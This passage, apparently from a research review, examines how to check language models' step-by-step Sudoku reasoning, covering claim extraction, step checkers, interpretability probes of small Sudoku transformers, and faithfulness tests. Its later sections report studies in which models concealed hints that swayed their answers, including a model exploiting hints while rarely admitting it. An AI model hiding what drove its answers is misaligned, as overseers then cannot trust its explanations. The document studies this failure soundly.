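The program's verdicts are only as reliable as the graph. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen rule applications by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. They counted a link as wrong if even one premise was missing, and this caused most of the errors. Invented links were less common.

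That is good enough to compare large groups of traces but not to judge one argument. If errors were independent, every link in a five-step argument would be correct only about a quarter of the time.

Repeating the extraction on the same trace gave similar but not identical claims. The average overlap between two runs (the number of claims in both, divided by the number in either) was 79% for traces from DeepSeek V3.2 and 98% for traces from Qwen3. The team also reports that efficiency varied by only 1.9% across six extracting models, but their table shows averages from about 0.15 with GPT-5.2 to 0.22 with GPT-OSS. The DeepSeek traces were the least efficient with all six, so the ranking of the models seems to depend less on the extracting model than the efficiency values do.

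### Other ways to check each step

Making the model write checkable steps can avoid the need for extraction. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried this on logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who owns which pet. The model states one fact per turn in a fixed format. A program tracks the values still possible for each person, rejects any fact that contradicts those already accepted, and fills in anything that must then be true.

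On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none when it reasoned step by step in ordinary text, 12 with the checker, and all 14 when the program also hinted at which unknown had the fewest possible values left. In a further test, hints alone led to a perfect score and the checker alone led to 72%. Choosing what to work on was apparently harder for the model than avoiding false statements.

A Sudoku version would catch some errors that a simple rule check misses. In the worked row, it would reject a 2 in r5c3, because r5c1 and r5c2 would then both have to be 7. But as Usmanova and colleagues point out, the program guarantees only that a fact is consistent with the earlier ones, not that it follows from the clues, so a lucky guess would pass. The program itself also makes many of the deductions in the finished solution.

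*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the free text and has a model translate it into a small formal language in which every step must declare its premises. A program checks the arithmetic, the constraints it can execute, and whether each premise comes before the step that uses it. A language model judges the rest. The team tested this on competition mathematics, robot planning and family relationships, but not on puzzles like Sudoku.

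As a safeguard, their translation uses one model to extract the problem's rules and facts without seeing the trace, before another model translates the reasoning. A translator that saw both at once might leave out a rule that the reasoning breaks. The equivalent for Sudoku is to take the grid and rules from the puzzle file, not from the model's description of them.

Checkers made for Sudoku mostly test the moves rather than the reasons given for them. The one in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) compares the grid before and after each step to see whether the step changed an existing digit or repeated a digit within a row, column or box. The paper's solver guesses when no cell has exactly one candidate left, and the checker passes a wrong guess until it causes a clash.

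A model can also judge reasoning traces without hand-written rules. In *ViGoR-Bench*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the intermediate images that image and video models produced while solving tasks, including Sudoku. With scores grouped as bad, moderate or good, Gemini agreed with human experts on 73% of process scores when given the correct answer and 68% without it. These figures cover many tasks and qualities such as sharpness, so they don't show how well Gemini judges a Sudoku deduction. Still, they are low for a check meant to find one faulty step among fifty.

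Other researchers compare a model's argument with a known proof. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReEfBench*, generate logic problems so that they can verify how deep a model's reasoning has gone. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) compares the proofs that models write with the shortest proofs available. By that standard, a direct chain would be efficient, though it would not be under the flow formula.

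### A proposal for adding a technique ranking

None of these systems checks whether the techniques claimed in a trace were available on the grid, or how they compare with the techniques needed to solve the puzzle. The procedure proposed below would check both, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

Several parts of an automatic checker already exist. Programs such as HoDoKu can find the techniques, and Berdoz and colleagues' system extracts claims. The closest work on labelling is *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026), which studied networks that fill in blanks in any order. It labelled Sudoku cells by the level of technique that a reference solver needed to fill them. Those labels describe cells in a puzzle rather than steps in a model's written argument.

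The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a solver with the ranked techniques to find the puzzle's required level.
2. Split the text into steps, each with a conclusion and a stated reason, and mark the steps that belong to a trial.
3. Label each step with the easiest technique that fits both its conclusion and its reason.
4. Keep a running grid, and check that the technique's pattern is present in it when the step occurs.
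5. If the check fails, call the step false if its reason or conclusion contradicts the solution. If the reason isn't true yet but other deductions would make it true, count those deductions as missing steps.
6. Compare the level of each sound step with the required level.

If a reason fails but the solver can prove the conclusion from the running grid, the program should record the fault, keep the conclusion and carry on. Otherwise one slip would make every later step look wrong.

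The worked row can serve as a test, with three cells added from row 2. The relevant cells are:

| Cell | Digit or candidates |
|---|---|
| r5c1 | {2, 7} |
| r5c2 | {2, 7} |
| r5c3 | {2, 5} |
| r5c4 | {5, 8, 9} |
| r5c5 | {8, 9} |
| r2c3 | {5, 9} |
| r2c5 | {8, 9} |
| r2c8 | **6** |

Suppose the puzzle's required level is the naked pair. An invented trace and the verdicts on it might look like this:

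| Step in the trace | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| r5c1 and r5c2 can only be 2 or 7, so r5c3 is not 2. | Naked pair | Sound, at the required level |
| So r5c3 is 5. | Naked single | Sound, below the required level |
| r2c8 is 5, so r2c3 must be 9. | Naked single | False reason, because r2c8 is 6 |
| 8 fits nowhere else in row 5, so r5c4 is 8. | Hidden single | One missing step |
| If r5c5 were 8, r2c5 could be neither 8 nor 9, because r2c3 is 9. So r5c5 is 9. | Trial | Sound, above the required level |

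All four digits in the trace are correct, so checking the final grid would reveal no errors. In the third step, r2c3 is correctly 9, but the reason is the 5 that the trace has just placed in column 3. In the fourth step, 8 still fits in r5c5. To rule it out, the trace needed to place the 8 in r2c5 first. The trial in the last step is valid but unnecessary, because r5c4 is already 8, which leaves r5c5 as a naked single.

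The existing claim checker would probably catch the false 5 in r2c8, since it contradicts the solution. But it would not check whether 8 fits elsewhere in row 5, because that depends on the state of the grid at that moment. It also has no ranking to compare the trial against.

Most steps in any solution are below the required level, because even a hard puzzle consists largely of singles. But if *every* step in a supposedly complete solution is below that level, the solution must have a fault, as the earlier argument about stuck grids showed. A step above the required level might mean that the model was searching, but it is not an error, and people also use harder techniques than they need to.

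### Objections to the procedure

Extraction errors are the most serious practical problem. Most of the errors Berdoz and colleagues found were missing premises, which the procedure could wrongly count as gaps in the model's argument. Checking the running grid helps. If the extractor records only r5c1 as a premise for the naked pair, the program can still detect from the grid that r5c2 completes it. But this check is lenient, because it also passes a trace when the model never took r5c2 into account. A researcher could report two results, one counting any pattern present on the grid and one counting only the facts cited in the text.

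The checker's error rate is also measurable. HoDoKu can print a solution as a list of named steps. Someone could delete some steps and corrupt others, then have a model rewrite the list as prose. The checker should find exactly those faults. Real traces are messier than rewritten solutions, so people would also need to label some real traces by hand. Until then, a high count of missing steps could be due to the extractor's errors as much as the model's omissions.

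In traces that mix search with deduction, a model may try a digit without writing "suppose", or drop a trial without noting it. If the program misses the end of a trial, withdrawn digits will stay on the running grid and make every later check unreliable. Many traces print the whole grid from time to time, and the program could use these printed grids to correct the running one. Where it can't tell a trial from a deduction, it should leave the passage unlabelled and report how much of the trace is unlabelled. The procedure should work better on written explanations, though those may leave out the search altogether.

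Some labels will also be arbitrary, because one step can have several valid names. Always choosing the name of the easiest technique that fits the stated facts makes the labels consistent, and the program should record which candidates each step removed so that another researcher can apply a different ranking. The limit on missing steps is also a judgement. A reason that becomes true after one more deduction is a small omission, but "2 is already in row 5" may become true only thirty steps later. It seems more accurate to call that a false statement than to count thirty missing steps, so researchers would have to set a limit in advance.

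A solver should determine the required level, not the puzzle's difficulty label. In the benchmark by Berdoz and colleagues, the labels depend on grid size and the puzzle generator's settings. All four models failed every "Human easy" Sudoku, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved every "Human normal" one. The paper lists the easy size as 9×4, so that level may well be faulty.

Finally, every type of puzzle needs its own claims, rules and techniques. Berdoz and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable drawback of checking reasoning. Rule checks are easier to provide than technique rankings, and the software Waugh used can already test positions in 94 kinds of puzzle. Far fewer puzzles have technique rankings. For those without one, a researcher could use Demystify's approach and measure each step by the smallest set of constraints that justifies it. This would show how much a model skipped between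 claims, but it would be weaker evidence of whether a person would have taken the same step.

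## Networks trained on known solving steps, and what is found inside them

A checker can compare a model's text with the grid, but not with the computation that produced the text. The second comparison is easier with a small network trained only on Sudoku. Researchers choose the solver whose steps the network imitates, so they know which techniques were used in every training example. After training, they can measure or alter any part of the network.

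The networks described here are transformers, like most language models, but most are much smaller. Several have about 42 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions.

### What a solver's order teaches

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a network on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles. They kept only puzzles that their solver could complete using seven techniques: naked singles, hidden singles, locked candidates, naked pairs, naked triples, XY-wings and unique rectangles. Each training example listed the givens, then the other digits in the order the solver had placed them.

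The examples left out every step that only removed candidates, so five of the seven techniques never appeared in them. For the worked row from earlier, the training example would show a 5 going into r5c3 but not the naked pair that ruled out the 2, so the network would have to learn to predict the 5 without being shown that step.

The order of the digits made an enormous difference:

| Order of digits in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
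|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Left to right, top to bottom | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Solver's order | 94.2% | 87.2% |

With the solver's order, keeping the five most promising partial solutions at each step instead of one raised the share of puzzles solved to 94.21%. The team also tried logic grid puzzles, and the program again solved almost none with random order but about 92% with the solver's order.

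A network that has to start with r1c1 must work out that digit in one step, even if it depends on thirty others. In the solver's order, each digit is a fairly short deduction from the digits already on the grid. Choosing the next cell was harder than deducing its digit. When the solver chose each cell, the network trained on the solver's order got 99.02% of cells right. The random-order network reached only 54.6% with the same help, so it hadn't learned the deductions either.

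The network was worse at spotting cells made easy by their box than cells made easy by their row or column. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the input included each cell's row and column numbers but not its box. People are usually thought to find boxes easier, and Sudoku Explainer gives its lowest difficulty scores to hidden singles in boxes. Even for the easiest techniques, then, what is easy for a network may depend on how it receives the grid.

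The researchers also tested whether the network keeps track of candidates. The test reads the network's ordinary outputs, although their abstract describes it as linear probing. For every empty cell, they made the network predict a digit and took its top *k* choices, where *k* was the number of candidates the solver had left for that cell. If the solver had {2, 5, 8} and the network's top three were 2, 5 and 9, the overlap was two thirds. The average overlap rose from 93% with 35 cells filled to 99% with 75 filled.

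This test favors the network because it supplies the correct number of candidates and includes only puzzles the network solved. Near the end of a puzzle, most cells presumably have one candidate left, so the overlap mainly measures whether the network gets the digit right.

The outputs clearly carry information about candidates, but this doesn't show that the network uses pairs or XY-wings. The average mixes digits that a cell's row, column or box rules out directly with digits that only a harder technique removes. A separate figure for the second group would be much more informative.

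### Solving the same puzzles without the techniques

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a network of the same design on the steps of a simpler solver, which uses only naked and hidden singles. When these run out, the solver guesses a digit and fills in the singles that follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries another digit in the same cell. The training sequences include the wrong guesses, with markers for each guess and dead end. Where several singles were available, any of them counted as a correct next move during training.

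This network solved 98.9% of random puzzles and 99.5% of those that Shah and colleagues' seven techniques can solve. On the latter, their network solved 87.2%, or 94.2% when it kept five partial solutions. The new network was not trained on pairs, triples or wings. Even if a puzzle's required level is the XY-wing, a correct solution is no evidence that the network has learned anything like that technique.

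The researchers then trained a second version, using only successful attempts, to guess more efficiently. They found that about 99.8% of random puzzles need at most one guess, if it is the right one. They call such a guess a backdoor, because filling in singles then completes the grid. The network makes a guess and fills in singles, and if that doesn't solve the puzzle, it starts again with no memory of the attempt. The median number of guesses was 1.5.

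The text of a successful attempt consists of singles, one unexplained digit, and more singles. A reader who saw only that text would not know how many guesses had failed. If the puzzle has only one solution, the finished grid proves that the guess was right, but the text gives no reason for the digit when the network places it.

### Reading a network with linear probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) published the most detailed study of a Sudoku network's internals, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained a network with the same dimensions as Shah and colleagues' on 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones.

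Their training traces came from a solver that works in a fixed order of priority:

1. Write down all available naked singles, in random order.
2. If there are none, write down the hidden singles, also in random order.
3. If there are none of those either, pick one of the cells with the fewest candidates and try its digits in random order, withdrawing any that lead to a contradiction.

Each of the 729 possible placements, such as a 3 in r1c3, has its own token. Other tokens mark the end of the givens, the start of a guess and a failed guess, but no token records why a step was taken.

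As a transformer processes a sequence, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, 576 of them in this network. Each of the eight layers reads these numbers and updates them. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a particular fact from the list. For a yes-or-no fact, the formula is

P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives a total, which σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. If the list had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. σ converts this to 0.82, so the probe's output would be yes.

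Researchers choose the weights using puzzles for which they know the answer, then test the probe on others. The network itself doesn't change. Kniazev and Fijalkow used 5,120 puzzles to fit their probes and 1,280 to test them, and read the numbers at the token that marks the end of the givens. They asked three kinds of question:

| Question | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
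| Is this digit a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Does this row, column or box contain this digit? | 243 | 100% |

The perfect scores came from the middle layers. For candidates, a cell counted as correct only if the probes were right about all nine digits.

The probes were worst at recovering which digit is in each cell, although that is how people usually picture a Sudoku grid. To place the next digit, the network mainly needs to know which digits each row, column and box already contains, because a digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when it is missing from that cell's row, column and box. These facts don't reveal what a cell contains. For example, if there are 6s in r5c9, r4c1 and r9c3, then row 5, column 3 and the box around r5c3 all contain a 6, even though r5c3 itself is empty.

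The weights of the candidate probes fit this account. Researchers can compare two lists of weights by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the weights for each candidate were the sum of three equally large, unrelated parts, one each for the cell's row, column and box. For the same digit, two cells that share one unit would then have a similarity of 1/3, because one of their three parts would be the same. The similarity would be 2/3 for cells that share two units and 0 for cells that share none. In layer 6, the averages were about 0.33, 0.65 and 0.

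These are only the candidates that remain after crossing out digits already in the row, column and box. The probes did not test whether the network also rules out digits by pairs or wings, and its training solver never used those techniques.

### Testing whether the network uses what the probes find

A probe can recover a fact that the network never uses. To test for this, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activations along the probe directions on 300 grids, as if the digit about to be placed were already in the cell's row, column and box. The placement's score averaged 16.8 before the edit and fell by about 25 when they edited the middle layers. The network's highest-scoring placement changed in more than 99% of cases.

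The changed choices are weaker evidence than the larger fall in the score in the middle layers. Editing the earliest layers also changed the first choice at least 95% of the time, although the researchers' other tests suggest that the network has not yet formed this representation there. Even in the middle layers, at least a quarter of the new choices were not valid placements on the original grid, so the edit probably affected more than the intended facts.

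They also tested individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Several heads in the middle layers read mainly from particular rows, columns or boxes, and lower the scores of digits already there.

Researchers can check what a part of a network does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. Here they replaced a head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles, so it carried no information about the current puzzle. They then measured how the scores of illegal placements changed in the head's own region and in a similar region elsewhere.

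| Region the head reads | Change in its own region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head therefore helps enforce the rules in its own part of the grid. A player does roughly the same when crossing out candidates, although the network handles many units at once.

### Ninety-one neurons for naked singles

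Each layer also contains 3,456 neurons, which respond to patterns in the numbers and then add to those numbers. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last layer for neurons that respond strongly when a particular cell has exactly one candidate and much more weakly otherwise. They found 91. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

When one of these neurons fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount and hardly affects other cells. It therefore determines whether the network fills that cell now, not which digit goes there. The earlier parts of the network have usually ranked the digits already, and they put the correct digit ahead of the other eight in 98.8% of about 1.07 million naked singles.

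The researchers ablated these neurons on 1,000 grids that each had two naked singles. They removed the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill, and compared the effects on both cells.

| Placement | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The naked single whose neuron they removed | −11.4 |
| The other naked single | +0.7 |

A fall of 11.4 in a placement's score divides its odds by about 90,000 relative to a placement whose score stays the same. The probability of the first placement fell by 0.59, and most of that went to the other naked single. This is strong evidence that the neuron controls its own cell rather than naked singles in general, because both cells were on the same grid and only one was affected much.

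So at least one technique that players have named has an identifiable mechanism in at least one small network, which would let researchers test a stated reason against the network itself. Suppose a cell is both a naked single and a hidden single, and the network stops filling it when its naked-single neuron is removed. An explanation that mentioned only the hidden single would be valid, but it would omit the naked single that triggered the placement, and comparing the text with the grid could not reveal the omission.

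Kniazev and Fijalkow say their work shows that researchers can recover an end-to-end account of how a transformer solves such a problem, but they traced only naked singles in this detail. They did not work out how the network finds hidden singles or chooses its guesses. Hidden singles would be a particularly useful next step, because finding them requires comparing several cells rather than counting the candidates in one. To study pairs, wings and chains, researchers would need a network trained on a solver that uses them.

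The training traces may also have made such a neat mechanism more likely. The solver always wrote down every naked single before trying anything else, so the network needed to recognise exactly when a cell had one candidate. The researchers tested one size of network and one kind of trace, and don't know whether the same neurons would appear with other sizes or traces.

General language models are even further removed. They learn from all kinds of text, have no single token for "3 in r1c3", and may write several paragraphs between two digits. Such a model might recognise naked singles without anything like a separate neuron for each cell.

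### Five strategies in five notations

Another way to study the link between text and computation is to teach one network several strategies and see what changes inside it when it switches between them. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) does this with a modified transformer. A normal transformer applies its layers in a fixed order, but in this one a small component called a router chooses which layer to apply next and can repeat or skip layers.

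They trained a version with 360 million parameters on 20 million Sudoku solutions. Each solution followed one of five strategies and used that strategy's own notation:

| Strategy | Example of a step |
|---|---|
| Naked singles, row by row | r5c5 = { 5 } |
| Hidden singles in rows, then columns, then boxes | row3 5 -> r3c7 |
| Hidden singles in boxes, one digit at a time | 3 box4 -> r6c3 |
| Placing a digit and listing the cells it forces | set r5c5 = 5 : r5c2 -> { 2 } |
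| Search from the first empty cell, lowest digit first (x marks a rejected digit) | r1c3 = 1 x |

Only the router could see which strategy a solution was supposed to follow. After training, the researchers worked out a typical sequence of layers for each strategy. They then removed the strategy label and forced the network to use one of these sequences on new puzzles. Almost every solution followed the corresponding strategy.

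The team separately measured whether the solution used the right notation, whether its placements were correct, whether every stated deduction was correct, and whether the final grid was correct. The network scored close to 100% on all four.

The notation alone is weak evidence that the network used the strategy. Rahmani and colleagues chose puzzles that all five strategies can solve, so several descriptions of the same step are often true. In their sample puzzle, r2c9 must be 5. One solution records 5 as the only candidate in the cell, another records the cell as the only place for a 5 in column 9, and a third records it as the only place for a 5 in the top-right box. The network could find the 5 in the same way each time and change only the notation.

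All three stated deductions are true, so they pass a check for validity. The researchers call a solution that passes this check "rule-faithful", but the check doesn't show that the steps describe the network's computation.

The search strategy raises a similar problem. The sample solution tries and withdraws dozens of digits on a puzzle that singles can solve. To reproduce that kind of text, the network has to write wrong digits in the right order, even if it has already worked out the correct ones. A written search therefore doesn't prove that the network was searching. Researchers could probe the network as it writes a wrong digit to see whether the correct one is already recoverable.

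Forcing the network to use a particular sequence of layers gives better evidence that it does something different for each strategy. But in Sudoku, the sequence might control only the notation. The team's maze experiment avoids this problem because all five methods use the same notation, a list of visited cells, and differ only in the order of the visits. Forcing a method's sequence produced that method's order nearly every time, so the layers can control more than the notation.

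A similar Sudoku experiment could have the network write only cells and digits, whichever strategy it follows. Researchers would then have to tell the strategies apart by the order of the placements, which would still not show how the network worked out each digit.

### Whether a network fills easy cells first

All these networks learned an order from a solver. Kim and No studied masked diffusion models, which can fill blanks in any order. The network is trained to predict hidden digits in a solution from the visible ones. To solve a new puzzle, it normally fills the blank it is most confident about, then predicts the remaining blanks again.

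The researchers named the confidence shortcut after a mistake they found in networks doing addition. Given two 32-digit numbers, a network would sometimes fill in a digit confidently before it had worked out the carry that the digit depended on. On sums where a carry had to pass through at least 28 columns, a network with standard training got 99.2% right when it filled in the digits in its own order, and all of them right when it had to start from the units.

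Kim and No tested whether a technique ranking offers the same kind of help in Sudoku, by telling the network to fill the easy cells first. They used their labels for each blank cell to set the order. The labels run from level 0 for singles, through subsets, fish and wings, and forcing chains, to level 4 for cells that their reference solver could fill only by search. The table shows the share of blank cells that the network filled correctly with each filling order. The last column is for PUMA, a training method that reveals digits in the order of the network's own confidence.

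| Order of filling | Standard training | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Order of a solver that uses singles and search | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Technique level, easiest first | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| The network's own confidence | 62.9% | 75.3% |

Filling cells in order of technique level worked only slightly better than filling them at random, and clearly worse than letting the network choose the order. The result for addition was the opposite, and the researchers treat Sudoku as a case where confidence is a useful guide.

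Technique levels may still be relevant to which cells are easy for the network to predict. Sorting by level can put cells in an impossible order. For example, a cell that becomes a naked single only after a forcing chain has filled another cell may have level 0 and come first, before there is any simple way to fill it. The solver's order avoids this problem but includes cells that the solver filled by guessing. Kim and No point out that the network must then predict digits that the solver could confirm only later.

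The levels also provide little information about the hardest puzzles. In some of them, at least 95% of the blank cells are at level 4, so the levels barely separate them. With standard training, the network filled 40.7% of blanks correctly on these puzzles in its own order and 38.2% in random order.

These figures compare accuracy, not the orders themselves, so the network's order could still partly resemble the ranking. A simple check would be to record each cell's level as the network fills it and see whether the levels tend to rise.

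### Reasons written after the move

Unlike these networks, the one that Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained in *Search, Fail, Recover* explains its moves in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles as part of a project to teach models to abandon failed attempts. At each step, the model writes out the whole grid with one more digit or goes back to an earlier grid, and a program checks every grid.

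In one version of the task, each new grid comes with a short reason. To create the training data, the team gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, two consecutive grids from a known solution. They asked it to explain why the new digit was "the only valid option for that cell" without mentioning the second grid. The larger model therefore had to justify a digit it had been shown, in text that read as if the digit had been deduced from the first grid alone. The program didn't check these reasons.

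The 4×4 grid from the first section shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the solution starts by placing a 2 in r1c2, where 4 is also a candidate. The 2 is correct because it fits nowhere else in row 1. But the prompt is about the cell, so the larger model might try to rule out the 4 instead, and falsely write that row 1 already contains one. The example would stay in the training data because the next grid is correct. In harder puzzles, the solution may fill a cell before there is any short reason for its digit, but the prompt still requires one.

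The smaller model then learns from these examples to write the next grid and the kind of sentence that usually follows it. Training rewards it for matching the examples on both, but does nothing to make the sentence describe how the model chose the digit. The model could choose digits by some computation that has no name and still learn to write "row 1 already has a 1 and column 3 has a 4". Such a sentence may well be true of the grid, particularly for easy steps, but the model would have produced it by predicting what a justification looks like, and it could produce a false one in the same way.

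The order of the text makes this more likely. The grid comes before the reason, so the reason cannot affect the digit it explains, although it may affect later digits.

Models trained with reasons solved fewer puzzles. The first two rows below are for the full method, which includes practice recovering from failed attempts, and the others are for training on correct solutions only.

| Training and test puzzles | Without reasons | With reasons |
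|---|---|---|
| Full method, mixed difficulty | 82% | 58% |
| Full method, hardest puzzles | 66% | 34% |
| Correct solutions only, mixed difficulty | 65% | 31% |
| Correct solutions only, hardest puzzles | 48% | 20% |

Beresnev and colleagues hoped that the extra text would give the model more computation before each prediction. They acknowledge that it seems to have done more harm than good. The results don't show why. False reasons may have caused the harm, but so may the need to learn much longer outputs from the same number of puzzles.

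A more informative experiment would train one model on reasons that a solver had verified, and another on the same reasons shuffled between steps. If both models solved the same number of puzzles, the content of the reasons was probably not helping. Putting each reason before the grid would allow it to affect the solving.

The method also hides part of the model's search from the reader. When the model goes back to an earlier grid, the software deletes the failed steps from the text. In the main version, it replaces them with a short note giving the reason for the failure and the attempt's first and last steps. Because the software writes this note, not the model, the note is a reliable record that an attempt failed, but it leaves out most of what the model tried.

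A solver that records its own deductions could supply true reasons for training, as HoDoKu's step lists do. This would remove the false statements and probably make the model's explanations more accurate. The explanations might still be unfaithful, because the model could learn to give the solver's reasons without learning to solve puzzles the same way.

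## Tests of whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers can rarely follow a large language model's computation as closely as Kniazev and Fijalkow followed naked singles in their small network, but they can change something the model reads or writes and see whether its answer changes. If a written step helped produce the answer, altering that step should often change the answer. If a stated reason is the real one, the answer should depend on the facts it cites.

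### Changing a written step

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' written reasoning short, paraphrased it and added mistakes to it. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes similar experiments in which models often reached the same conclusion after researchers altered their reasoning.

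What a test on a Sudoku can show depends on which part of the trace the researcher alters. Suppose a trace on the worked row says that r5c1 and r5c2 can only be 2 or 7, so r5c3 is not 2, so r5c3 is 5. If the researcher changes the 5 to a 2, the model will probably put a 2 in its final grid, because the final grid mostly repeats digits from the trace. That would show that the model copies its own digits, but not that the naked pair played any part in producing the 5.

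A better test is to change the stated reason, for example from "r5c3 is not 2" to "r5c3 is not 5", and let the model write the digit. If it writes 2, the stated reason influenced the digit. If it writes 5, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its own text or may have detected the error by rechecking the grid. A written correction makes the second explanation more likely, but a model can also recover from the error without writing a correction.

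### Planting a hint

Another test is to plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it, as in Young's comparison of traces with visible answers. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six types of hint. They counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

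Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. How often a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for opinions attributed to someone else (53.9%). Young had expected it to be lowest for hints hidden in metadata and hints that exploited the grading.

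The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that relied on someone's opinion, classifiers in one comparison agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). Even so, the most generous classifier would not raise a 25% rate enough to count as reliable disclosure.

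Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds for other models, an explanation is least likely to mention outside help when the help was correct, which is also when checking the final grid would reveal no problem.

A helpful hint's effect is hard to isolate because the model might have found the digit anyway. Giannoulis and colleagues found that one correct guess is enough to make nearly every random Sudoku puzzle solvable with singles alone. A researcher could therefore take puzzles that a model fails, reveal one such digit in a casual remark, and see whether the model now succeeds. If it does, and its explanation presents that digit as a hidden single, a program can check whether the hidden single exists. If there is no hidden single, the explanation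 omits the hint and gives a false reason for the digit.

Hint tests cover only the influence that the researcher planted. A model may mention a hint and still misdescribe everything else it did.

### Whether a model knows what its answer depends on

Researchers can also ask the model what would change its answer, then make that change and see whether the answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models were bad at identifying such changes.

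When the models made small edits to an input, the edits often failed to change their answer, and those that did change it were usually larger than necessary. Prompting the models to predict their own behaviour first did not help significantly.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Larger models more often proposed edits that changed their own answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Most of the edits stayed close to the original text, so the larger models weren't succeeding by rewriting everything.

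*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict how it would answer a related question. They predicted better with the model's own explanation than with one that a different model had written for the same answer. This held for all five model families, even though the substitute explanations came from very capable models. The result suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its behaviour that another model's does not, which is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations are pure invention.

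Other tests compare the facts an explanation cites with the facts that change the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this for three models on two sets of questions and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) checks whether a cited fact is necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that keeping it preserves the answer while other things change. It tested the top three factors cited by eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models when recommending advisors and monitoring prompts.

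Sudoku suits these tests because logic determines which facts *should* affect the answer. In the worked row, the 5 in r5c3 depends on the candidates of r5c1 and r5c2, but not on those of r5c4 and r5c5. If a model cites the naked pair but its answer changes when only the candidates of r5c4 change, it was probably relying on something else.

### Whether the explanation contains enough information

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, developed a general test of sufficiency that doesn't require researchers to plant a hint or choose which facts to vary. It asks whether the explanation alone pins down how the model would answer. The procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues present it, has four steps:

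1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and generates other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each of those inputs.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the model's answers to the original question.

If the explanation contains everything that mattered, the answers should be distributed in the same way. For an input *x*, an explanation *e* and a possible answer *y*, the condition is roughly

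P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x′) × P(x′ | e)

where the sum runs over the alternative inputs *x′*. The left side is the probability of the answer on the original input. The right side is its average probability over the alternatives, weighted by how likely the model is to generate each one. The researchers' score, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), uses information theory to evaluate this.

Suppose a model puts a 5 in r5c3 with probability 0.9, and explains that the cell can only be 2 or 5 and that r5c1 can only be 2 or 7. This is the faulty explanation from earlier, which leaves out r5c2. The model then generates four rows that fit the explanation. In two of them, r5c2 still has the candidates {2, 7}, and the model answers 5 with probability 0.9. In the other two, r5c2 can also be 8, so the 5 is no longer forced, and the probability falls to 0.3. The average over the four rows is 0.6,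 well below 0.9, so the explanation is insufficient.

If all four rows had kept {2, 7} in r5c2, the average would have been 0.9 and the same explanation would have passed. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same answer for every input that fits the explanation. A researcher therefore has to choose a distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues chose one based on which inputs the model itself treats as fitting the explanation.

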